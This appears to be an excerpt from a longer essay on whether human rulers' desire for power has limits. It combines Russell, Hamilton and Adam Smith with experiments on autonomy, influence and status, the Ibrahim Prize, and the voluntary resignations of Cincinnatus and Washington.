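In *Power* (1938), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell says that many people who keep seeking power simply love it. He contrasts humans with the boa constrictor, which eats and then sleeps until it is hungry again. The Persian king Xerxes, for example, already had plenty of food, clothing and wives when he set out against Athens. Russell thinks there is no limit to the triumphs people daydream about, and that they will work for any they think possible. On this view, a person's ambition may look small only because their opportunities are small. Russell adds that people with little power may wrongly think a little more would satisfy them.

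In *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, his lecture on receiving the Nobel Prize in Literature, Russell (1950) names four desires that nobody can fully satisfy: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. He considers love of power the strongest of them in important men. He argues that only omnipotence would satisfy it completely and that having power strengthens it. He says that wealthy women before 1914 took more and more pleasure in commanding their servants as they grew older, and that autocrats become more tyrannical as they experience the pleasures of power.

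If this is right, giving a person power would strengthen his desire for it rather than satisfy it. But Russell's evidence consists of anecdotes, and some of them have other explanations. Autocrats may grow harsher because they have made more enemies, as Hobbes would expect. Russell also describes two Estonian girls who came to live with his family after nearly starving in a famine. They had plenty to eat, yet they spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. He attributes acquisitiveness to a mixture of fear and the desire for necessities, so the girls seem to have kept seeking security, as Hobbes describes, after the danger had passed. A ruler who won office in a civil war might be equally slow to believe that he was safe.

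Russell's best example of a love of power for its own sake is Baron Holstein, who Russell says controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. Holstein lived in a slum, refused invitations to court and blackmailed the Chancellor with secrets he had collected. He sought neither wealth nor fame. But Russell also says that Holstein used the blackmail to impose the foreign policy he preferred, so even Holstein may have wanted power partly as a means to an end.

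*Power* (1938) argues that a man who wants power as a means starts with some other desire, while a man who wants it as an end chooses whatever objective he is most likely to achieve. By this test, Pyrrhus seems to have wanted power as an end, since he chose Sicily partly because it would be easy to take. The test is imperfect, though, because a king worried about his safety might also begin with the weakest neighbour.

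People who want power for its own sake might still want only a limited amount, just as people enjoy a hot bath and still get out. In the opening chapters of his 1938 book, Russell writes that love of power is almost universal in limited forms but rare in its absolute form, and that love of ease, pleasure and sometimes approval restrains it. He also says that people like power over matters they feel competent to handle and otherwise prefer to follow somebody else. A woman who enjoys running her household, for example, would probably not want a prime minister's power. Russell's claim that the desire is infinite therefore fits only some people, though he thinks they are the ones who shape events.

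If a ruler became completely secure, Hobbes would expect him to stop seeking power for protection and perhaps turn to something else, while Russell would expect a ruler who loved power to want still more. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning people to rule countries, but psychologists and economists have run much smaller experiments on what people want from power.

### Experiments on autonomy and influence

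The most direct evidence that power can satisfy the desire for it comes from *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016), which reports nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. The studies separated the wish for autonomy from the wish for influence, and found that gaining autonomy satisfied the desire for power but gaining influence did not. Participants who experienced their power as autonomy wanted power for that reason, whereas the experience of influence didn't predict how much power they wanted.

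If this pattern holds generally, a person who has escaped other people's control has much less reason to seek more power. A junior doctor who wants to run the department because she hates her rota might lose interest if she could set her own hours. But giving an ambitious person more subordinates probably won't satisfy them.

In two of the studies, with 205 Americans and 181 Indians recruited online, the researchers assigned people to groups and asked them to recall a time when they had control over others, had no control over others, were free from others' control or were under it. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers combined the ratings from these studies with ratings from 112 people in an older study and 298 new participants, mostly women of about 19 who took part for course credit. The new participants wrote about the event they recalled for seven minutes, then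 rated how much influence and autonomy they had had.

The table gives the main differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive number means the event named first was rated higher.

| Remembered events | Rating | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having control over others, compared with lacking it | Influence | 1.62 | 0.37 to 2.87 |
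| Being free from others' control, compared with being under it | Autonomy | 2.10 | 0.84 to 3.37 |
| Having control over others, compared with lacking it | Autonomy | 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.77 |
| Having control over others, compared with being free from their control | Autonomy | −0.70 | −1.29 to −0.11 |
| Having control over others, compared with being under their control | Autonomy | 1.41 | 0.78 to 2.04 |
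| Having control over others, compared with a neutral event | Autonomy | −0.09 | −0.69 to 0.51 |

People who remembered controlling others felt far more autonomous than people who remembered others controlling them, but no more autonomous than people who remembered something neutral, such as a shopping trip. Leach and colleagues had expected influence to increase autonomy. They suggest that gaining influence can restore autonomy to people who have lost it without raising it above the ordinary level. But the confidence intervals are wide, so a moderate increase over the neutral group remains possible.

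A survey of 266 students then measured their general sense of influence and autonomy. The two had a modest correlation of 0.21. The link was strongest among students who felt they had little power and mostly weakened or disappeared among those who felt more powerful.

These figures measure how remembered events felt, not how much power anyone wanted afterwards. Together with the results of Lammers and colleagues, though, they suggest how people could keep seeking power without being satisfied by it. Suppose an employee with a domineering boss is promoted and feels much freer. He may conclude that promotions bring freedom and keep seeking them, even though managing fifty people leaves him no freer than managing five. Pyrrhus's plan has the same flaw, since ruling Carthage wouldn't have made drinking wine any more enjoyable.

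In *Power and Choice* (2011), M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and four colleagues proposed that having power over others and having choices in one's own life both satisfy a general need for control. If so, people who lack one should want more of the other, and people who already have one should benefit less from gaining the other. Six experiments supported these predictions.

The Association for Psychological Science's press release *It's All About Control* describes several experiments. In one, participants read a description of a boss or an employee and imagined themselves in the role. They could then buy eyeglasses or ice cream from a shop with three options or a shop with fifteen. Those who felt powerless were willing to drive further or wait longer for the shop with more options. In other experiments, people whom the researchers had deprived of choice expressed a stronger desire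 for a powerful position. People with power, choice or both could be content, while those with neither were distinctly dissatisfied.

The researchers call this a threshold effect. Suppose, for example, that a person's sense of control is 2 out of 10 with neither power nor choice, 8 with either, and 9 with both. Whichever she gets first adds 6 points, and the other adds only 1. The finding therefore supports diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that anybody had enough. The experiments also compared having power with lacking it, so they didn't test whether somebody with a thousand subordinates wants ten thousand.

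One objection to the research on autonomy is that some people might enjoy influence even when it does nothing for their own freedom. Economists have shown that people value making decisions even when it doesn't raise their earnings. *Allure of Power* (2025) explains that earlier researchers attributed this to either an illusion of control or a preference for autonomy. But people in those experiments had some control over their own outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether they cared about influence over others at all.

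Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, removed that complication. They recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose between two ways of dividing points between two strangers. One division gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other division gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second stranger an amount that changed over ten rounds. The researchers wanted to find two divisions that the participant liked equally. These choices did not affect the participant's own payment.

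She was then shown the same pair of options with two new strangers and could choose for them herself or let another participant choose. Since she liked the options equally, she had no practical reason to care who chose. Nobody would see her decision, so she couldn't gain prestige from it. If she still gave up some of her own points to make the choice herself, the researchers inferred that she valued influence for its own sake.

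Among the 1,514 people for whom the researchers found a suitable pair, 41.4% paid to keep the decision, 39.8% would not pay either to keep or to avoid it, and 18.8% paid to avoid it. Those who wanted the decision gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average. Some of this might be error, because a participant who slightly preferred one division after all would have had a practical reason to choose for herself. The researchers checked how consistent each person's choices were across repeated rounds, which should limit the problem.

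The results show that many people want influence as a final goal, which counts against a strong reading of Lammers and colleagues in which people want power only to be free. But they don't show that the desire has no limit, since someone may pay a little to make one decision and be happy to stop there. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017) come closer to testing this because, according to Gomez-Martinez and Herz, everyone in their laboratory experiment already had influence over others and could gain more. They too found that people value power over others, but they think the preference probably varies across areas of life. For example, someone who likes deciding how strangers divide money may not want to run a meeting.

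### Success and the next target

People may also want more power after gaining some because success changes what they think they can achieve. Psychologists have studied this through the level of aspiration, the result a person aims for on the next attempt at a task. Carboy, in *Relationship Between Level of Aspiration, Academic and Personality Factors*, traces the term to Tamara Dembo's research on anger, in which the participant said publicly what he aimed to achieve.

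In a typical experiment, someone might throw ten rings at a peg, land four and announce that she will try for five. She may then raise her target if she beats it or lower it if she falls short. Researchers record how far her result falls from her target and how she sets the next one. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies*, from 1951, lists several such measures, including how rigidly people stick to a target. It also lists influences that researchers had examined, such as personality and what other members of a group had achieved.

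In 1944, Dembo, Kurt Lewin, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the early experiments and found that success tends to raise the next target and failure tends to lower it. *Level of Aspiration*, a university teaching summary, describes the same pattern in learners and adds that more able learners set themselves higher goals.

A rising target doesn't necessarily mean a stronger desire, even though it looks like escalating ambition. The ring-thrower may have wanted to land all ten rings from the start and only gradually discovered how good she was. She may also have named a modest target because missing an ambitious one in public would be embarrassing. To tell whether success made her want more, an experimenter would have to measure what she would give up for each extra ring before and after she succeeded.

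The distinction may not matter much to the people a ruler might conquer. If Pyrrhus always wanted Carthage but admitted it only after taking Sicily, the Carthaginians would be in the same danger as if the wish were new. The distinction matters more to anyone deciding whom to trust with power, because a candidate with large but dormant ambitions could honestly describe modest plans.

Unlike landing a ring, capturing a province can also provide soldiers and taxes for the next attempt. Suppose a king always aims for 20% more land than he holds, and each conquest makes him strong enough to achieve the next. After ten successes he has about six times as much land as he started with, although he never aimed for more than a modest gain at a time. The ring-thrower's targets stop rising when her skill stops improving or she reaches the maximum of ten.

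The same rule can also lower ambition. A ruler whose targets follow his results should want less after a defeat, so strong neighbours may restrain him for as long as they last, even if nothing in his character does.

### From ordinary participants to heads of state

Most participants in these experiments were students or people who took surveys online, and how well the results apply to rulers depends on what each experiment measured. The tendency to raise a target after success probably applies to rulers fairly well, because it requires only that people learn from results, which rulers also get. It is harder to assume that autonomy will satisfy a ruler's desire for power.

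One reason, which also applied to the survey of ideal wealth, is that people who seek office may not be typical. Russell argues that where institutions let anyone compete for power, it usually goes to people who love it exceptionally. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people differ widely in how much they value influence, which is consistent with part of this argument. A contest for high office might attract many of the 41.4% who paid to keep a decision and very few of the 18.8% who paid to avoid one.

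Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people who valued influence more cared less about equality. These people were more likely to say that authoritarian rule, by a strong leader or the army, is a good way to run a country, and less likely to say the same of democracy. The researchers found these correlations in the general public and didn't study officeholders. But if the same pattern holds among candidates, those who value influence most would also be the least attached to the institutions that limit it.

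The experiments also leave out the danger of losing power. The monarchs Herd describes risked torture and death if they lost it, but a student who spends seven minutes writing about lacking influence has nothing to fear from the person who gains it.

A single session also can't test Russell's claim that the love of power grows over years of exercising it. Somebody who enjoys imagining being a boss might become bored after a decade of the real job, or might become unable to give it up. Whether power satisfies the desire for it could differ between a mayor whose neighbours argue with him and a dictator whose staff agree with everything he says.

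Autonomy also means something different for a head of state. An employee can gain it through flexible hours or a private office, and her colleagues lose very little. A president already has that kind of autonomy. The people who still control him are mostly judges, legislators, journalists and voters. To free himself from them, he has to weaken their control over him, which usually means gaining influence over them. He might want only autonomy, as Lammers and colleagues' participants did, and be satisfied once he had it, but by then nobody else could remove him.

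## Esteem as a limit and as a spur

A ruler who has freed himself from judges, journalists and voters may still want them to think well of him. The argument's third premise relies on this wish. If clinging to power would lose him esteem, he has a reason to leave even without a court forcing him out. But the same wish can keep him in office, because anyone who cares about outranking others has to worry about rivals all his life.

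There is some evidence that people lose respect by seeking it. *Be careful what you wish for* reports five studies in which people gave less status to those who seemed to want it badly. In two, the researchers asked workers about their colleagues, and in the other three they varied how much a person appeared to want status. The penalty arose mainly because a strong desire for status looked selfish, and it shrank when the person also seemed to care about others. So a president who plainly enjoys office may lose respect by seeking another term. However, the penalty depends on appearances, and he can avoid some of it by having his supporters organise a petition urging him to stay.

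### Hamilton and Smith on fame and rank

The American statesman Alexander Hamilton thought the desire for esteem could make presidents govern well if they could hope to stay in office. In *Federalist 72*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, he argued against barring presidents from re-election. He called love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" and expected it to lead a president to take on long and difficult projects for the public benefit. But he thought a president who knew he must leave before finishing such a project would not begin it, since his successor might ruin both the project and his reputation.

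Hamilton expected a ban on re-election to have worse effects on less noble presidents. A greedy man who knew when he had to leave would steal what he could before then, though he might have settled for his salary if good conduct could keep him in office longer. An ambitious man who knew he had to leave however well he served would be "much more violently tempted" to seize a chance to stay in power, whatever the personal danger.

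Suppose a president values staying in office at 10, private life at 2 and a failed coup at −10. If the law will force him out whatever he does, he gains from attempting a coup when its chance of success is above 60%. If good conduct would give him an even chance of another term, behaving well is worth 6 to him, and the threshold rises to 80%. Public admiration for presidents who retire could have the same effect. If it raised the value of private life from 2 to 6, the threshold would be 80% even if the law still forced him out.

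The protection Hamilton describes lasts only while the president thinks he can win re-election. Once he loses, he is in much the same position as a president whom the law forces out. Hamilton also warns that a president who has served long enough for his passion for power to have "acquired the force of habit" would resist a ban on re-election, perhaps with the support of voters who resented losing their favourite. But if the habit grows with time in office, each re-election makes the eventual departure harder.

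Hamilton asked whether a country would be more peaceful with half a dozen former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts". The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith had already described such people in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He says that few statesmen who lose their positions ever get over their ambition. Most are bored by private life and happy only when talking about their former greatness or trying to recover it. He thinks the one reliable way to stay free of ambition is never to enter a court.

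Smith argues that people seek wealth and power because they want others to notice them with sympathy and approval, since even a labourer's wages can buy food, clothing and a house. If he is right, material comfort does little to limit ambition. His example is a king of Macedon whom the Romans defeated and paraded through their city. The king could expect to live out his days in comfort and safety, which is roughly the life Cineas recommended to Pyrrhus. He despaired anyway, because he had lost the crowd of flatterers and dependants who used to watch his every move.

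Smith offers anecdotes rather than a count, and both the king and the "discarded statesmen" had lost power against their will. A ruler who leaves by choice may keep much of the public's attention, as Washington did. But Smith's account suggests that an ambitious ruler who mainly enjoys being watched would need lasting attention in retirement, because brief praise on his last day won't make up for decades of obscurity.

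### Being respected and being respected more than others

Every surgeon in a hospital can have her colleagues' respect, but only one can be the most respected. It therefore matters whether people want to be respected or to be the most respected.

There is strong evidence that people want some kind of respect. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields. They define status as esteem together with the deference people willingly show. They conclude that well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on status, and that people of different cultures, ages and personalities desire it.

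Some psychologists had left status off their lists of basic human motives, apparently in part because money and power don't strongly predict happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that neither is the same thing as status. For example, a supervisor who got his job through nepotism can give orders to subordinates who don't respect him, and a dictator can be in the same position. The review gives good reason to think that the dictator would miss his subjects' respect. But it deliberately leaves out studies of power and dominance, so it doesn't give good reason to think that he would give up any power to get that respect.

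In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people want respect or superiority. In a laboratory, 226 students in groups of five completed a questionnaire and rated one another based on invented scores. The researchers then told each student that the group had rated his or her status at either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the other members had averaged either 4 or 6. They then measured the students' mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

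Students felt better when their own rating was high, and also when other people's ratings were low. Those with a 6 felt better if the others had a 4 than if everyone had a 6, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. This last comparison involved only about 110 students and could have missed a modest difference, so Anderson and Hildreth go too far when they say it refutes the idea that the students cared about their absolute level of respect at all.

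Their second study was an online survey of 715 people. Each person imagined belonging to a group in which their own status was 5 out of 7 and everyone else's averaged 6. They could move to another group in which everyone else's status averaged 4, but most would have to accept less respect themselves. Each person saw only one of seven versions of this choice.

| Own status after moving | Weight on relative status (γ) at which moving makes no difference | Share who chose to move |
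|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

In the middle column, a person's satisfaction is in effect *s*/*a*^γ, where *s* is her own status and *a* is the average status of everyone else. If γ is 0, she doesn't care how much respect others get, and if γ is 1, she cares only about the ratio of her status to theirs. Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average γ of 0.52, so people gave about equal weight to how much respect they received and how it compared with other people's.

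At that weight, if everyone else's status rose by half, a person would need about 23% more status to feel as satisfied as before. Halving everyone else's status would raise her satisfaction by 43%, slightly more than she would gain if everyone's status doubled, including her own. A ruler with the same preferences might therefore find it easier to disgrace his rivals than to govern better. This is consistent with the first row of the table, where three-quarters of people preferred the group in which others were less respected, even though their own status was the same in both.

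The last row is harder to explain. Moving gave those people less respect and kept their ratio to everyone else the same, yet 27% chose to move. Some may have compared the gap in points, which shrank from 1 to 0.67, and others may not have thought hard about the question. Anderson and Hildreth suspect the opposite error, that the answers understate how competitive people are, because people may be too embarrassed to admit it.

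Neither study found that narcissists were reliably more competitive about status than other people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All*, the psychologist Stathis Grapsas and colleagues suggest that narcissists may instead have less to restrain their desire for status. Nobody can satisfy that desire for long, they say, because social hierarchies keep changing, but most people also want close relationships, which hold it in check. If so, a narcissistic ruler may pursue status further than his subjects would, even if he wants it no more than they do.

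### Whether people with more want less

In research published in 2020, Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens found that people with more wealth and status also had a stronger desire for them. This suggests that people don't seek wealth and status only to make up for a lack of them. Writing for SPSP, Wang explains that they first asked more than 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes or higher social class agreed more. The same pattern appeared in survey data from over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions. According to the University of Queensland's *The more you have, the more you want?* (2019), social class also predicted agreement with statements such as "I want to have high status in society".

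These surveys can't show that having money makes people want more of it, since people who want money badly may be more likely to get rich. So the researchers ran two experiments in which participants imagined starting a new life in a fictional society called Bimboola. Those randomly assigned to be wealthy chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays, while those assigned to be poorer chose among shabby houses and cheap old cars. The wealthy group then expressed a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more strongly that their wealth defined them, which the researchers think explains the difference. But choosing imaginary luxuries for ten minutes is a weak substitute for being rich, and it may simply have made participants think about luxury.

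The result seems to conflict with Bain and Bongiorno's finding that Americans with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. But Bain and Bongiorno looked at particular goods, such as a second car, while Wang and his colleagues asked about wealth itself. A rich person may have every car they want and still care about being rich because it is part of how they see themselves. Smith would have expected this, since he thought the rich valued wealth mainly for the attention it brought.

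Jetten points out that wealthy people who lose their money may also lose their sense of who they are. Something similar could happen to a ruler who has thought of himself as the president for twenty years. If so, many years in office would make leaving more painful, even for someone who at first wanted the job only moderately.

Greater economic inequality also seems to increase people's desire for both wealth and status. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) reports evidence for this from surveys and from experiments with 321 and 596 participants. A society in which a few people rise far above the rest may therefore make its members keener to join them.

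### When the wish for esteem restrains a ruler

Esteem restrains a ruler only if he values the opinion of an audience that admires restraint. He must also be unable to frighten its members into praising him or to replace them with people who will.

A ruler has some choice about whose opinion to value. Anderson and colleagues point out that status depends on the group, so someone can have high status at work and low status in her family. A general who has seized power may care what his officers think and ignore the newspapers, and a ruler far cleverer than his subjects might not value their admiration at all.

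Not every audience admires restraint. Smith thought that most people admire wealth and greatness, and that only a few truly admire wisdom and virtue. He says that Louis XIV won the esteem of Europe mainly through his rank, looks and bearing. Citizens may also respect a ruler for staying. Anderson and colleagues argue that people give status to those who seem able and willing to help them. If so, a public that thinks only its president can win a war may see his retirement as desertion.

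The condition about coercion explains why esteem restrains most people better than it restrains rulers. Smith observes that people of middling rank are never powerful enough to be above the law, and their success nearly always depends on the good opinion of their neighbours and equals. A grocer who cheats his customers loses their respect and then their business, whereas a head of state depends less on what others think of him and has more ways to stop them from saying it.

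### The Ibrahim Prize

Mo Ibrahim, a British-Sudanese telecoms billionaire, tried to create an audience that meets these conditions when he set up the Ibrahim Prize for Achievement in African Leadership in 2006. Campbell writes in *Mo Ibrahim Foundation's Indictment of African Presidential Leadership* that the prize is for elected African heads of state who governed well and left office in accordance with the constitution. A winner receives $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life.

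Apart from an honorary award to Nelson Mandela, six people won the prize between 2007 and 2024:

- Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique (2007)
- Festus Mogae of Botswana (2008)
- Pedro Pires of Cape Verde (2011)
- Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia (2014)
- Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia (2017)
- Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger (2020)

The prize had no winner in the other twelve years, including 2023 and 2024. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) says that it gives the prize only to exceptional candidates, and not necessarily every year.

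The prize fits the conditions fairly well. An independent committee chooses the winner, so a president can't promote or dismiss the judges as he could his own ministers. The rules explicitly reward leaving on time. Mogae, who chaired the committee when Issoufou won, was a former president and earlier winner whose opinion another president might well value.

It is much less clear whether the prize has ever persuaded anyone to leave, because the winners might have left anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Niger's Mahamadou Issoufou Awarded Mo Ibrahim Prize for Excellence in African Leadership* (2021) notes that Issoufou was already due to step down after two terms when he won. The prize had existed for years by then, so the hope of winning it could have influenced him earlier, but the award is not evidence that it did.

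The years without a winner don't show that the prize failed, either. A president who leaves on time but governed badly doesn't qualify, so several presidents may have left lawfully in a year without an award. A better test would measure how much more or less often African presidents left on time after 2006 than before, and compare that with the change over the same period in places without such a prize. Even a clear increase wouldn't show whether the honour or the money was responsible.

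The prize also offers least to the rulers whose departure would matter most. In the earlier example, it might raise the value of private life from 2 to 6 for an admired president, which would discourage him from attempting a coup. But a president who has stolen from the treasury and jailed his opponents has no chance of winning the prize. Private life may be worth much less than 2 to him, because he could spend it in prison.

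### A ruler surrounded by flatterers

Suppose a president's ministers, party and newspapers praise him every day. He may value their opinion highly, but they have no reason to admire restraint, because most of them would lose their jobs if he left. He can also replace any of them who suggests he retire. Of the three conditions, only valuing an audience's opinion is met, and by itself it makes him more likely to stay.

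Praise from people who fear a ruler is also very weak evidence of what they think. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the public admires him. When citizens are free to speak, perhaps 90% would praise him if the public admired him and 20% if it didn't, so hearing praise from one of them should raise his estimate to about 82%. When they are afraid of him, perhaps 100% would praise him if the public admired him and 95% if it didn't, so the same praise should raise his estimate only to about 51%. A ruler who wants to know whether people respect him therefore has a reason to let them criticise him.

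Smith tells how Louis XIII summoned the elderly Duke of Sully, and the courtiers whispered and smiled at the duke's unfashionable appearance. Sully told the king that Louis's father used to send the buffoons out of the room before asking for advice. Honest advice depends on the ruler wanting to hear it, however, and Louis could have sent out Sully instead of the courtiers.

A ruler can't control foreign leaders or future historians, and he may care what they think. But foreign leaders may prefer a reliable ally to one who retires on time, and historians have written a great deal about conquerors. Smith says that even posterity gives Louis XIV a good deal of respect.

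Smith thinks that a ruler who rose through crimes can't enjoy applause. However loudly his courtiers praise him, he remembers what he did and knows that others must remember it too. Smith cites Julius Caesar, who dismissed his guards but remained suspicious, and who knew that men whose friendship he wanted were plotting to kill him. This may be true of Caesar, but nobody can check how often tyrants feel secretly ashamed, and shame needn't lead to resignation. It could lead a ruler to seek a victory great enough to make people forget how he gained power. Smith himself says that ambitious men expect their future successes to have this effect.

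A ruler may also believe his flatterers. He then thinks he already has all the esteem he could want, and retiring would be the surest way to lose it.

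## Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers have retired anyway, but they support the argument's fourth premise only if they had a real choice. A departure counts as voluntary relinquishment, as defined earlier, if it passes five tests:

1. The power was real, which rules out figureheads.
2. The ruler could have kept the power at tolerable risk. A president whose last legal term is ending can often stay only by attempting a coup.
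3. Nobody forced the exit. Bismarck fails this test, because he resigned as German chancellor in 1890 when his emperor demanded it.
4. The ruler gave up control as well as the title. A founder who makes his son chief executive but still approves every contract has given up very little.
5. The ruler did not take the power back. A leader who retires in spring and returns in autumn has taken a holiday.

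The table applies these tests to eight departures by six rulers.

| Departure | Real power? | Could have kept it? | Unforced? | Gave up control? | Stayed out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnatus, 458 BC | yes | for about five more months | yes | yes | no, but the senate recalled him |
| Cincinnatus, 439 BC | yes | for about five more months | yes | yes | yes |
| Washington, 1783 | an army, but no government | doubtful by December | yes | yes | no, he became president in 1789 |
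| Washington, 1796 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, apart from an army command in 1798 |
| Mandela, 1999 | yes | for five more years | yes | yes | yes |
| Sulla, 79 BC | yes | probably | yes | mostly | yes |
| Diocletian, AD 305 | yes | doubtful | disputed | yes | yes |
| Deng, 1987–90 | yes | yes | yes | no | never fully left |

Washington in 1796 and Mandela pass the tests most clearly. Sulla, who had thousands of his fellow citizens killed, passes almost as clearly, so passing doesn't make someone a good ruler. It also doesn't show why a ruler left. He may have been tired or ill, or wanted to protect his reputation or obey the law, and only some of these reasons suggest that his ambition had a limit.

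### Cincinnatus

The story of Cincinnatus comes from Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), a history of Rome that Livy began more than four centuries after the events. In 458 BC the Aequi, a neighbouring people, trapped the consul Minucius and his army inside the Roman camp. Five horsemen escaped with the news, and Livy says Rome panicked as if the city itself were surrounded. The other consul seemed unequal to the crisis, so the Romans chose Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus as dictator, an official with almost complete authority for the length of an emergency. The senate's messengers found him digging or ploughing on his four-acre farm, and he sent his wife to fetch his toga so that he would be properly dressed to hear them.

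Cincinnatus suspended all business and ordered every man of military age to report by sunset with five days' food and twelve stakes. His army marched through the night, fenced the Aequi in with the stakes and forced them to surrender. He resigned on the sixteenth day, although Livy notes that the appointment ran for six months.

Cincinnatus therefore gave up about five and a half months of power. To rule beyond those months, he would have had to break the law, using an army of citizens who had left home with food for five days. Custom also required a dictator to resign once he had dealt with the emergency. Cincinnatus did this unusually fast, but his legal term would have ended by the end of the summer or soon after, whatever he wanted.

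Cincinnatus was also more involved in politics than the image of the plough suggests. Rome was in a long conflict between the patricians, a hereditary class that dominated high office, and the plebeians, who made up most of the population. Cincinnatus was a patrician who opposed the plebeians' demands, and his son Caeso had led gangs that broke up their meetings. According to Livy, the plebeians who saw Cincinnatus arrive thought that a dictator had too much power and that he was even more dangerous than the power itself.

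The plebeians had some reason to worry about Cincinnatus. One of them, Volscius, had given the evidence that drove his son Caeso into exile. Livy says Cincinnatus would have resigned straight after his victory parade, but he stayed on until an assembly had tried Volscius. The tribunes, whose job was to protect plebeians, were too afraid of the dictator to obstruct the trial, and Volscius went into exile too. Cincinnatus therefore spent part of his famous sixteen days as dictator pursuing a family grievance. When he resigned, he handed power back to a senate and consuls from his own class, which is much easier than handing it to an enemy.

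His second dictatorship, in 439 BC, is a less admirable example. Spurius Maelius, a rich man from outside the patrician families, had bought grain during a shortage and given it to the poor. Officials accused him of collecting weapons and planning to become king. The consul complained that citizens' right of appeal left him too weak to act, and proposed making Cincinnatus dictator. Cincinnatus at first refused. According to Livy, he asked why the senators would expose him to such a struggle at the end of his life, and accepted only after they had praised him at length.

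Cincinnatus summoned Maelius, who ran, and the dictator's deputy Servilius caught and killed him. In Livy's account, Cincinnatus congratulated Servilius and told the crowd that the killing was lawful even if Maelius was innocent of treason, because he had ignored a summons. Cincinnatus resigned after 21 days, according to the traditional account. Livy adds that the episode made him so unpopular that people used it as a pretext for unrest, and that a later tribune accused Servilius of putting a citizen to death without trial. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in a passage that Ellopos reproduces, could hardly believe that a man who had never even been a tribune seriously hoped to be king. He also thought the dictator's appointment broke laws that the Romans had sworn to keep, since nobody could appeal against him.

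Historians disagree about how much of this happened. Fronda (2005) contrasts T. J. Cornell, who thinks the ancient accounts preserve a framework of real events that later writers embellished, with Gary Forsythe, who doubts that anyone can know many of the details. Many historians reject the account of the enormous fine that supposedly left Cincinnatus with only his small farm, and some suspect that the dictator of 439 BC was another member of the same clan. If the sceptics are right, the story is better evidence of what later Romans admired than of what one Roman did. It would still have some bearing on the third premise, because a society that tells its politicians this story gives them an audience that admires restraint.

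Livy offers the story to people who value nothing but riches, as a lesson that a man can be satisfied with little wealth. It is much weaker evidence that a man can be satisfied with little power. Eight years after his first resignation, Cincinnatus stood for a place on a board of ten men with supreme power, and lost. His age comes up only as a reason for refusing the second dictatorship. When he gave up the first, he had already received a gold crown from his soldiers and a parade through the city. The legal limit on a dictator's term, and the custom behind it, explain his resignations better than any loss of ambition.

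### Washington's resignation in 1783

George Washington, who commanded the American army in the war of independence, resigned before Congress at Annapolis on 23 December 1783. Teaching American History's *Cincinnatus Reborn* describes the ceremony, which two congressmen had planned. Washington bowed to the members, who took off their hats but did not bow back, to show that the army was under civilian control. Many people compared him to Cincinnatus. The painter Benjamin West later reported that George III had called Washington "the greatest character of the age".

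When George Washington resigned his commission in December 1783, he had little army left to give up. Congress was short of money, so he had sent two-thirds of his troops home in June. The last British regiments had sailed from New York in November. Had he wanted to seize the country that winter, he would have had few soldiers, no money to pay them and no enemy to justify keeping them.

George Washington could have seized power more easily in the spring of 1783 than in December, when he resigned his commission. In March an anonymous letter circulated in the army camp at Newburgh, New York, urging unpaid officers to refuse to disband if peace came. Washington called the officers together and talked them out of it. In June a few hundred mutinous soldiers in Philadelphia surrounded the building where Congress was meeting, and its members fled to New Jersey. Several thousand men under a popular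 commander could surely have driven Congress out too.

Frightening Congress would not have given Washington control of the country. Congress could not levy taxes, and the thirteen states had their own governments, revenues and militias. He would have had to bargain with the states or fight them one by one, with soldiers who were already angry about their pay and would have expected him to provide it. The most he could have kept at tolerable risk was command of a shrinking army and perhaps the ability to bully a weak Congress. He did turn down a chance at something larger in the spring, although taking it would have meant risking his life and property in a civil war.

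If Washington made a real decision to give up power, he made it at Newburgh or when he let the troops go, and the ceremony at Annapolis confirmed it. To judge whether a ruler gave up power freely, it helps to look at the last moment when he could have kept it, which may come well before he leaves.

The speeches at Washington's resignation suggest that duty mattered a great deal. Washington told Congress, "under whose orders I have so long acted", that he had finished the work it had assigned him. Congress praised him in reply for "invariably regarding the rights of the civil power through all disasters and changes". Formal speeches are weak evidence of what anyone felt, but these match his behaviour over the previous eight years, when he usually deferred to Congress even though it could not feed his men.

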